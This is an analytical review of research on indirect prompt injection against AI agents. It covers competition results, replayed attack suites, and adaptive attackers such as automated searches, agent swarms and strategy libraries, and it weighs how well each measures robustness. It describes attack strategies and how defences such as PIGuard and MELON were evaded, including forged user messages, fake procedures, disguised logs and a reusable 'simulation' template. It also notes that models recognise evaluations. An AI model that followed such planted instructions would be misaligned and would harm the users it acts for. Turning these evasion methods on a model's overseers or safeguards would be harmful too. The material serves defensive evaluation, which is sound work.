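*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in indirect prompt injection that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and several AI developers. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Competitors could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause.

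An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user. In the phishing example, the agent would have to send Alice the link and then give the user an ordinary reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the attempts that got Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, only 23.7% also met the conditions for the reply. A tester who cares about the action itself should record it separately, because the agent may have sent the link even when the attack was counted as a failure.

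Dziemian and colleagues then selected up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on all 13 models. Testing one more model on this set takes about 1% as many runs as the competition did.

Many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the researchers reran them on that same model. For the Claude and GPT models, 50% or more of the attacks worked again, about the same share as for several weaker models. An attack enters a library because it worked at least once, and sometimes that success was luck. A tester should therefore rerun the library on the old version as well as the new one. If half of the stored attacks fail on the new version, the tester needs that comparison to judge whether it improved, because the old version might also resist half of them on a second try.

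Attacks that had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones, while attacks from weak models seldom worked on robust ones.

| Model the attacks first beat | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% on the rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
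| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

A tester learns little about a robust model by replaying attacks that have worked only on weak ones. In the retest, 53% of the whole set worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5, but most of the attacks had first succeeded against less robust models. Opus 4.5 would probably have scored worse on a set with more attacks that had worked on robust models.

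Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat strong safety training exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But competitors broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack in every model. The comparison doesn't hold the scenario fixed, so it can't distinguish strong attacks from easy scenarios. Competitors also adapted attacks from one model to another, which may have made transfer look more common.

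Between 19% and 56% of the attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 failed when rerun once on another model, depending on the model. These results don't fully support the claim by Dziemian (2026), in the Gray Swan article *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack everything. However, an attacker with several of these texts could try them all.

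One attack template, reused with only minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. It presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. A single competitor submitted all 63 successful versions. A defence that stopped this template would block many attacks at once. Other methods transferred less well. When Dziemian and colleagues ranked the most successful strategies for tool use, coding and computer use, only one appeared near the top in more than one setting.

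The retest also allowed comparisons with models that hadn't been in the competition. Of the attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model because the set includes attacks chosen for having beaten the older one, but this can't explain the whole difference. At most 369 of the attacks, nine in each of 41 scenarios, came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would have worked on it, compared with at most 19% for Gemini 3 Pro.

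### Fixed sets at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic now replays attacks from this competition's follow-up, which had 28 new scenarios. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the set contains 1,130 distinct attacks that transferred well between models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
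|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Because the attacks stay the same, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% can't be due to weaker attackers. A team can also rerun the attacks before changing an agent's model. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but attackers beat GPT-5.6 Luna, a less capable version, within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. A developer who moved an agent from Sol to Luna would more than double its exposure to these attacks.

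Comparisons between companies' models are less exact. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through public services that may have had some. It also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the rest, because competitors had attacked that model while producing the set.

The shared set is still useful because companies otherwise publish results from different tests. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, VentureBeat lists an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported results on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, against an automated attacker, and in its own browser tests. A search found no description of how Google replays attacks from the competition.

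### Why a suite loses value

Software testers use the term "pesticide paradox" for the way a test suite finds fewer bugs as they keep rerunning it. Developers fix the bugs it catches and are left with any it can't find, just as a pesticide leaves behind the insects it can't kill.

Attack suites seem to become less informative as models improve. Anthropic retired ART after Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, because the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that ART attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and still close to 0% with 100. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated system for attacking agents, reports that earlier attack methods worked well against older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash but much less well against the latest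 ones.

When old attacks succeed less often, the model may have become more robust in general, or it may only resist the attacks in the suite. The second can happen. CAISI found that the strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time against the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI's later article on the Gray Swan competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, describes models' growing resistance to known static attacks as a key challenge for benchmarks. A suite that every version of a model passes can't rank those versions, but rerunning it can still show when a later version regains an old weakness.

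Developers may also train models on the suite's texts. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models so they could train defences. It held back part of the data to keep the benchmark useful and plans new rounds every quarter. Training on known attacks is a sensible way to protect users, but it makes those attacks a poor test of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

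Holding back some texts may not prevent this if the rest are almost the same. For example, the 63 versions of the simulation template could be divided between the training and held-out sets, and a model trained on some of them would have an advantage on the others. I found no evidence that this had happened, or that training on competition data had inflated a published score. A tester can check for this by rewording the stored attacks, as Shen and colleagues did with jailbreaks.

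A familiar attack might also reveal to a model that someone is testing it. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises a test as a test, though it doesn't always say so. This finding concerns tests in general, and no study was found that measured whether well-known attack wording makes recognition more likely.

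Whether resistance in a replay carries over to a real attack would depend on why the model resists. If it rejects the notice about Alice's link because the text looks hostile, it should also resist a real attacker who copies that text, but if it does so because the situation looks like a benchmark, the same words might work in a real Slack channel. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee resistance. In all ten runs of the memory attack, Opus 4.7 identified a possible injection or questioned whether it should save the information, but it still saved it in five of them.

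## How much do known attacks understate an agent's weakness?

An agent that resists every attack in a library may still be vulnerable to a new one written for it. Several research teams have tried both known attacks and newly made or revised ones on the same targets. The new or revised attacks nearly always succeeded more often, by about 10 to more than 90 percentage points. Novelty explains only part of the difference, because these attacks often also had more attempts, more information about the target or easier cases.

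### New attacks on a new model

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted existing attacks much better than the previous version. For these tests, CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the upgraded model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and scored them on user tasks they had set aside. The new attacks raised the best success rate from 11% to 81%.

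Setting tasks aside matters because an attack can work for reasons specific to one request. For example, a text that gets the phishing link to Alice by referring to Bob's article might fail when the user asks about a calendar. The new attack reached 81% on the tasks set aside, so it didn't depend on details like these. CAISI also found that the new attacks worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, although the team had written them for the workspace.

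The old and new attacks targeted the same agent on the same tasks, so easier tasks can't explain the gap. But the red team wrote the new attacks for the upgraded Sonnet, while the old ones predated it. Spending the same time adapting an old attack to that model might have worked nearly as well. CAISI doesn't report testing this, or how much the new attacks differed from known techniques.

### Fixed templates and automated search

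Known attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed sets of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

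The attack on the agent defences was an automated search, run on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One model proposes injections, another scores each attempt by how the agent responded, and a program picks past attempts for the first model to improve on. The search can query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. The table compares the search with a static attack, AgentDojo's default notice.

| Defence | Agent's model | Success of the default notice | Success of the search | Median queries to first success |
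|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard is a classifier that screens incoming text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as caused by planted text.

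The notice never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A tester who used only the notice would have missed the model's weakness and could not have told whether spotlighting helped. The search's success rate fell from 75% to 47% with spotlighting, which suggests that it did help, but Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary widely between runs.

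Extra attempts account for some of the gap, but many of the successes came early. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, half of the successful attacks took 13 queries or fewer.

The successful attacks were also less new than you might expect from their success rates. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the search that was completely absent from the literature or the internet. The search tried encodings, other languages and text disguised as system logs, all familiar from existing attack libraries, and adapted the wording to the scenario and to earlier failures. These results therefore show the limits of fixed text more than those of known techniques.

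Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo scenarios for $20,000 in prizes. Twenty-nine combinations of scenario, model and defence appeared in both the competition and the search. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search succeeded on 69%, but this compares the combined efforts of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

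A low success rate for known attacks is more convincing when the system's design limits what any planted text can do. Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that make an agent plan its tool calls before it reads outside content, because planted text can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. They caution that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences with an inexpensive automated search, reports that some system-level defences still gave protection. In the same experiments, PIGuard stopped every static attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the search succeeded 28.0% of the time.

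### Comparing different cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo with five static attacks and six adaptive ones. With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the most successful static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

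Three defences that looked strong against static attacks on Qwen3-4B were much weaker against adaptive ones. Switching from the best static attack to the best adaptive attack raised the success rate from 5.7% to 50.0% against PIGuard, from 6.0% to 30.0% against MELON, and from 4.5% to 25.0% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections.

These rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different cases. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on only 40 of them, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. They chose ten cases from each environment, looking for ones where a simple static attack had already beaten the undefended model. An agent is likely to do worse on such cases whatever the attack.

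The choice of cases could have a large effect. PIGuard's 5.7% corresponds to 24 of the 420 cases. If all 24 were among the 40 chosen cases, the static attack would succeed on 60% of those 40, more than the best adaptive attack does. That much overlap is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out, and the same arithmetic applies to MELON and MetaSecAlign. Reporting the static attacks' results on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

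Automated adaptive attacks can also miss weaknesses that old templates expose. In each of the selected cases, at least one of six simple templates had beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B, but the best adaptive attack succeeded in only 57.5% of them.

A search can also find no successful attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, tested it with an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but in most tests the attacker had none to learn from. *RAISED* doesn't count this as evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks, and limits its claims to static attacks.

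### Revising injections from real websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases for both kinds of attack. The researchers built a collection of web pages containing injections, most of which they had found on live websites, and sampled 1,024 tasks from it. In each task, a browser agent was first shown the original injection. If that injection failed, a program revised its text in response to what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all.

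Across seven models, the original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. After revision, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%.

The original injections also gave a misleading ranking of the models. They succeeded in 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 looked more robust. After revision, attacks succeeded in 65.23% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 had one of the lowest attack success rates with the original injections, 0.59%, and the highest after revision.

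Results also varied with the attacker's goal. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of tasks when the attacker only wanted to influence the agent's answer, but in 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. The average success rate across both kinds of goal therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes.

This experiment still doesn't isolate the benefit of revising the text, because each original injection got one attempt while its revised versions got up to 63 in total. The program could also change where the text appeared on the page. Replaying each original 64 times would show how much repetition alone achieves. The experiment also doesn't compare new attacks with reused ones, since every search started from a known injection.

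### A swarm of attackers against Gemini 4

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines whether frontier models have solved prompt injection. According to its review, static attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

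The team built a new dataset of 100 synthetic scenarios, each giving the attacker a harmless goal unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record blood pressure and heart rate in a health tracker. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool in its next turn, with almost exactly the right details.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model might refuse a harmful one only because it recognises the harm, while still being willing to follow instructions planted in a tool result. They also point out that harmless steps can add up to an attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

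The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes injections, tests them on the target and learns from the results. The agents also share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent gets 20 attempts, so the swarm gets up to 320 per scenario.

When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm and was also the target, attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. The success rate within 320 attempts was 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against each of the three open-weight models tested. Google's additional defences were switched off for the Gemini models.

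The result depended heavily on which model ran the swarm. Less capable Gemini models broke almost none of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a team that used one of them would have concluded that the target was nearly invulnerable. The type of search also matters. Kurakin and colleagues cite *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) as evidence that optimisation-based attacks do less well against larger and newer models.

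These results don't show that replayed attacks understated Gemini's weakness by a factor of more than 30, because the swarm had far more attempts and the two tests set different goals. In Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues set harmful actions as goals and usually required the agent to hide them from the user. A model may be more willing to take the harmless actions in the new scenarios, which would make those scenarios easier to attack.

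An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the test setup. In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, which have malicious goals, and succeeded in 6 (7.5%). With the same attacker and target, the success rate on the synthetic scenarios was about 89%. The malicious goals may not be the only reason for the lower rate, because the AgentDojo test allowed only 25 attempts and kept Google's additional defences on. A publicly available automated attack succeeded in 2 of the same 80 scenarios, but the difference between 2 and 6 could be due to chance.

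### Four things that the gaps mix together

The attacks in these comparisons differed in how new they were, but also in the number of attempts, how much the attacker knew about the target, and which cases they were tested on. The table shows one result from each study. In the attempts column, "one" means one try per scenario.

| Comparison | Known attacks | New or revised attacks | Same cases? | Same number of attempts? | Same knowledge of the target? |
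|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | Yes | Yes, when scored | No |
| Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence | 30% | 100% | Apparently | No: one against up to 800 | No |
| He and colleagues, PIGuard on Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 50.0% | No | No: one against up to 200 | No |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | Yes | No: one against up to 64 | No |
| Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models | Under 1% | 34% | No | No: a replay against up to 320 | No |

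Extra attempts made a large difference for the swarm. It broke 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, 21 of them only after the first 150 attempts. Its success rate was still rising, so the 34% isn't an upper limit. By contrast, the search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

**Knowledge of the target.** Two experiments measured more directly how much an attacker gains from knowing about the target. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker wasn't told about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when they gave the attacker full details of MELON, because it could then write text that had a different effect in MELON's second run. When Kurakin and colleagues let the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the reasoning of its target, Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker's success rate rose from zero to 8%.

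Real attackers often know less than the attackers in these experiments. Damianakis and Psounis note that outsiders, unlike AutoPI, rarely know an agent's setup, and that they risk detection with each failed attempt. An adaptive test can therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker, although a static test understates what a well-informed one could do.

**Choice of cases.** The vulnerable subset chosen by He and colleagues and the harmless goals in the Gemini test both suggest that a team can raise or lower its success rate by changing the cases. *AutoDojo* also reports that attacks work considerably better when the user's request leaves details unspecified. This may be because an agent that has to find out for itself what the user wants is more likely to follow instructions in what it reads.

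A newly written attack doesn't necessarily use a new technique. The search by Nasr and colleagues reworded familiar ideas, Chen and colleagues started from injections already on the web, and Kurakin and colleagues gave their swarm a stored set of strategies. CAISI's attacks may have been more original, but its article doesn't explain how they worked. None of the five comparisons shows that a new technique succeeds where an equally determined attacker using known techniques would fail.

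### A comparison that would isolate newness

To measure how much a technique's newness matters, a team would have to give known and new techniques an equal chance. It could start by choosing one version of the agent to test throughout and drawing scenarios at random, before anyone tries an attack. The team would use some scenarios to develop attacks and the rest to score them.

Two groups of equally skilled attackers would then test the agent, one using only techniques from existing libraries and the other using only techniques that the libraries lack. Both would have the same information about the agent, preparation time and number of attempts, k, at each scored scenario. A reviewer who didn't know which group had written each attack would check whether its technique was in the libraries, since an attacker trying to invent something may end up with a familiar idea.

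The team would also need each group to try texts that stay fixed as well as texts that they revise after failures. This makes four conditions. In the phishing example, they would look like this:

| | Fixed texts | Revised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Known technique | k notices in the user's name, all written before the test | A notice in the user's name, revised after each failure |
| New technique | k texts using an idea missing from the libraries, all written before the test | A text using that idea, revised after each failure |

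Let F be the success rate with fixed texts and R the success rate with revised ones. The usual comparison, between fixed texts that use known techniques and revised texts that may use new ones, then splits into two parts:

R(new) − F(known) = [R(known) − F(known)] + [R(new) − R(known)]

The first bracket is the gain from revising known techniques, and the second is the gain from using new ones. Suppose fixed texts with known techniques succeed in 5% of scenarios, revised texts with known techniques in 45%, and revised texts with new techniques in 50%. The total gap is 45 percentage points, but the new techniques account for only 5 of them. These numbers are invented because none of the studies above ran all four conditions.

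Attackers that make the same number of attempts may use different amounts of computation, because one may need a lot of training before its first attempt. Damianakis and Psounis therefore compare attackers that use the same total computation, including training. A team could report both comparisons, since the number of attempts matters if each failure might alert the defender, and total computation matters if the attacker can practise in private.

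The test would also have to be fairly large. If known techniques succeed in 30% of scenarios and new ones in 40%, a team needs about 350 scenarios for each type of technique to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer if it tested both types on the same scenarios and their results tended to agree. Kurakin and colleagues used 100 scenarios in their main test, and He and colleagues used 40 for the adaptive attacks.

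New attacks may also succeed more often because developers haven't yet trained their models on them. Measuring this effect would take a different experiment and a developer's help. A team could collect new attacks, group those that share a template, and give the developer a random half of the groups to train on. The team would then test both halves on the next version of the model. Because the split was random, any clear difference in success rate between the halves would come from the training.

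## Does starting from past successes narrow what gets tested?

A tester who starts from an attack that once worked has to decide how long to adapt it before trying something different. Adapting it may break the agent sooner, but it leaves fewer attempts for other kinds of attack. Several teams have measured this trade-off in automated searches, but there is much less evidence on human testers.

### What steers human testers

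A tool's default attack can become the one everybody runs. AgentDojo's default is the notice written in the user's name. Nasr and colleagues compared their search with it, and Damianakis and Psounis used it both as a baseline and as a starting point for their own attacker. A shared default makes results easier to compare, but it also means that many published figures apply to only one wording. The habit goes beyond AgentDojo, since Nasr and colleagues call it common practice to evaluate defences on a fixed dataset of known attacks.

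Checklists could also narrow testing. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software security risks, has put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications since 2023. Damianakis and Psounis count OWASP's scheme among those that sort injections by threat model, delivery or goal rather than by how attackers construct the text. A team could therefore try one template, tick off prompt injection and leave most techniques untested. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

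Companies also keep their own lists of attacks. Google says it finds and catalogues new attack vectors through internal and external programmes, including human red-teaming. Testers can use a catalogue to see what nobody has tried, but they can also limit themselves to the attacks it lists.

Competition rules affect which attacks are worth an entrant's time. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, published by FAR.AI, describes Gray Swan's platform, where anyone can join a competition and report the weaknesses they find. With hundreds of entrants, somebody may try an idea a small team would miss. But if entrants score by the number of scenarios they break, each has a reason to keep using whatever works. In Gray Swan's injection competition, one entrant got 63 successes from a single simulation template. The organisers of LLMail-Inject discouraged such reuse in their second phase by blocking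 earlier attacks and close paraphrases. No one appears to have run the same competition under both kinds of rule, so their effect on coverage is unknown.

The most direct evidence that past successes influence what people try next comes from Tensor Trust, where players were far more likely to copy an attack that had just beaten them than a comparable one they hadn't faced. But the players all had the same goal, which made copying unusually easy, and it isn't clear whether they copied attacks instead of trying new ones.

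In laboratory puzzles, people who learn one working method often keep using it when a simpler one is available, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Red-teamers may well do the same, but no study seems to have tested this. An experiment could give half of the testers an attack library and the other half only a description of the agent, then count the different kinds of weakness each half finds in the same time.

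### Refining one attack or sweeping a catalogue

Automated attackers are easier to study because researchers can change the starting point and keep everything else nearly the same. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, AutoPI, can start from a seed, a fixed text written in advance. On AgentDojo, the seed is the default notice. AutoPI can also go through its catalogue of 132 narrow types of technique, write one line for each, and refine the lines that fail. A tester can combine these steps in any order.

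After the first attempt, the attacker model receives the document where its line will appear. In the phishing example, this includes the end of Bob's article, so the model can write a line that follows on from a news sentence. The sweep starts with the types that Damianakis and Psounis thought most likely to work and leaves most encodings and translations until near the end. AutoPI stops work on a scenario after its first success.

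Damianakis and Psounis compared two ways of using these steps. Both start by trying the notice. The first then spends every remaining attempt refining it. The second tries all 132 types and then refines each failed line up to three times, for up to 529 attempts (1 + 132 × 4). The table compares the two after 529 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent's model. The catalogue groups its 132 types into 34 techniques, and a technique counts as covered if at least one successful text uses it.

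| | Refining the notice | Sweeping, then refining |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios broken | 67.0% | 42.9% |
| Techniques covered | 20 of 34 | 31 of 34 |
| Techniques covered by attempt 100 | 20 | 24 |

Refining the notice broke many more scenarios, but it found no new technique after the first 100 attempts, and 99% of its successes kept at least one of the notice's own techniques. The sweep found new techniques throughout. Even without refinement, it covered 26 techniques, although it broke only 24.4% of scenarios.

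AutoPI instructs its attacker model to stay close to the style of the text it is refining, so some of this narrowing is built in. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would stay close to the seed without that instruction.

The extra techniques also revealed few additional vulnerable scenarios. Refining the notice broke 68.2% of scenarios with its full budget of 601 attempts. Including the scenarios the sweep broke raised the total to 70.6%, about 23 more scenarios. A tester who only wants to know which tasks are unsafe would lose little by sticking with the notice. The sweep is more useful for finding what might still work after a developer has blocked the notice. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test this directly, because they didn't train a model on the attacks they found.

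Climbing the Hill broke more scenarios than either strategy for the same total computation as the sweep, but it was fairly narrow. In a longer run, more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority, and together they covered 21 techniques.

### When the starting attack is weak

A seed helps only if it suits the scenarios. AgentDojo's notice failed in all 41 IPI Arena scenarios when used unchanged. With 529 attempts, refining the notice produced successful attacks in 12 scenarios, while the sweep succeeded in 14 and covered slightly more kinds of attack.

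A difference of two scenarios is too small to show that sweeping works better there. But the comparison may understate how well the sweep works, because the attacker model declined some of the goals and returned no usable line in 24% of the sweep's attempts. Scenarios that stayed unbroken therefore received an average of 378 usable attempts.

The two strategies also did about equally well against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the study. The unchanged notice broke four of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. The refined notice and the sweep each broke six, though not all the same ones. The sweep's successes used nine techniques, and the refined notice's used five. Because each count comes from only six broken scenarios and one text can use several techniques, a single unusual success could change these counts considerably.

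### Is the sweep's coverage real?

AutoPI writes its attacks from the PIAtlas taxonomy, and Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage with the same taxonomy. The sweep might therefore score well simply because it follows that taxonomy.

To guard against this, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text three times without knowing which attacker wrote it or which technique the attacker model was aiming for. A technique counted if it appeared in at least two of the three labellings, or all three for Haiku. In the scenarios that the sweep broke, 78% of the winning texts used the intended technique. The labels therefore don't merely repeat AutoPI's instructions, though the attacker model seems to have used a different technique at times.

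Attackers with more successes have more chances to cover a rare technique, so the researchers also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. On average, the sweep's samples covered 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner, 16.5 for Climbing the Hill and 14.9 for the refined notice. On this measure, the sweep's lead is large over the refined notice but modest over PIMiner.

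In another check, the researchers measured how far apart the texts were without using a taxonomy. They had two language models turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They first masked the attacker's goal, because attacks with different goals would otherwise look different even if they used the same wording.

The results were mixed. With one model, the average distance was 0.47 for the sweep, 0.45 for PIMiner and 0.41 for the refined notice. With the other, PIMiner scored highest at 0.53, and the sweep, the refined notice and Climbing the Hill all scored between 0.48 and 0.50. The sweep scored highest with both models when the researchers excluded scenarios that the unchanged notice breaks. The exclusion is reasonable because those scenarios add 98 near-copies of the notice to the sweep's successes. Even so, the evidence that the sweep is broader is strongest when breadth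 is measured with the same taxonomy the sweep is based on.

A safety filter also blocked some of the calls to Claude, which left about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's without labels. The share was much smaller for AutoPI. If the missing texts used rare techniques, the comparison understates how much PIMiner and Climbing the Hill covered.

### Libraries of strategies

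An attacker can also start from a library of strategies that worked on earlier targets. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with the swarm they used against Gemini. Each entry in their library describes a strategy and includes examples of attacks that succeeded with it. At the start of each scenario, the program assigns every team of agents a strategy, which the team can abandon.

The experiment compared three libraries of attack strategies. The first stayed empty, so the agents had only a general instruction to explore. The researchers filled the second in advance by repeatedly attacking an older Gemini model, and kept it fixed during the test. The third began empty and grew during the test: whenever the swarm broke a scenario with an attack that matched no stored strategy, a language model wrote a new entry that later scenarios could use.

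The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted 150 attempts. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Model running the swarm | Empty library | Library prepared in advance | Library built up during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

The two models in the original table are the attackers, though they're easy to mistake for targets. The caption gives Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target throughout, and the figures for the prepared library match those for the same two attackers elsewhere in the paper.

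The prepared library let the weaker attacker break 18 more scenarios, but it let the stronger one, Gemini 4 Argon, break only one more. Gemini 4 Argon may have been able to find the stored strategies without the library. Both attackers gained much more from a library built up while attacking the current target, probably because it recorded what worked on that model.

However, a growing library also gives the attacker extra practice. By the last scenario, it can draw on what it learned from up to 320 attempts at each earlier one. A criminal with a single target wouldn't have this advantage, although one who attacks many users of the same agent might.

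These results show that past successes can make an attacker more effective, but Kurakin and colleagues didn't measure how many kinds of attack worked. They noticed that after trying the assigned strategies, agents running on Gemini 4 Argon checked the shared leaderboard more often and converged on promising strategies sooner. This probably helped them break scenarios, but it also left fewer agents exploring other ideas.

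*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tendency in PIMiner. Its strategy library starts empty. After each round of attacks, a language model sorts the successes by how they worked. It adds each success as an example to an existing strategy that explains it, and creates a new strategy only when none fits. It also uses failures to record where a strategy is unlikely to work.

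For a new scenario, another model chooses up to three strategies and is instructed to prefer a stored one whenever it plausibly fits. The attacker model then sees those strategies along with texts that have already succeeded in the same run. It can still combine them or try something new, but most of what it reads steers it towards approaches that have worked before.

Wang and colleagues built a library from attacks on four models in two benchmarks. It contained seven strategies, but two accounted for about 80% of the stored examples. One invents a procedure that the agent must complete before continuing, and the other forges a message from the user.

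A tester who kept only the two most productive strategies would have missed a rarer one that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that strategy, the text imitates someone the agent already trusts, and all eight examples of it came from attacks on that model.

Counting strategies can make a library look narrower than it is, because each strategy allows different techniques. When Damianakis and Psounis had PIMiner build a library on Qwen3.6-35B, the library's successful attacks on AgentDojo covered 22 of the 34 techniques, slightly more than the refined notice did. A library can also make attacks more effective. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a simpler attacker running on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 14% of the time without their library and 52% with it.

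### Rewarding attackers for variety

Reinforcement learning can narrow an attacker even without a stored library of past attacks, because each success makes the model more likely to write similar text again. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI encountered this while building an automated red-teamer. OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets together, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the targets for resisting them while still doing the user's task. In preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies.

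Wallace and colleagues responded by training the attacker against many targets, including models robust to different types of attack, which gave it a reason to look for each target's particular weakness. In an experiment with nine fixed targets, they took attacks that worked on one target and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. But two wordings of the same strategy can also work on different models, so this test doesn't show how many strategies the attacker had learned. The researchers judged the variety of the final model's attacks mainly by reading them.

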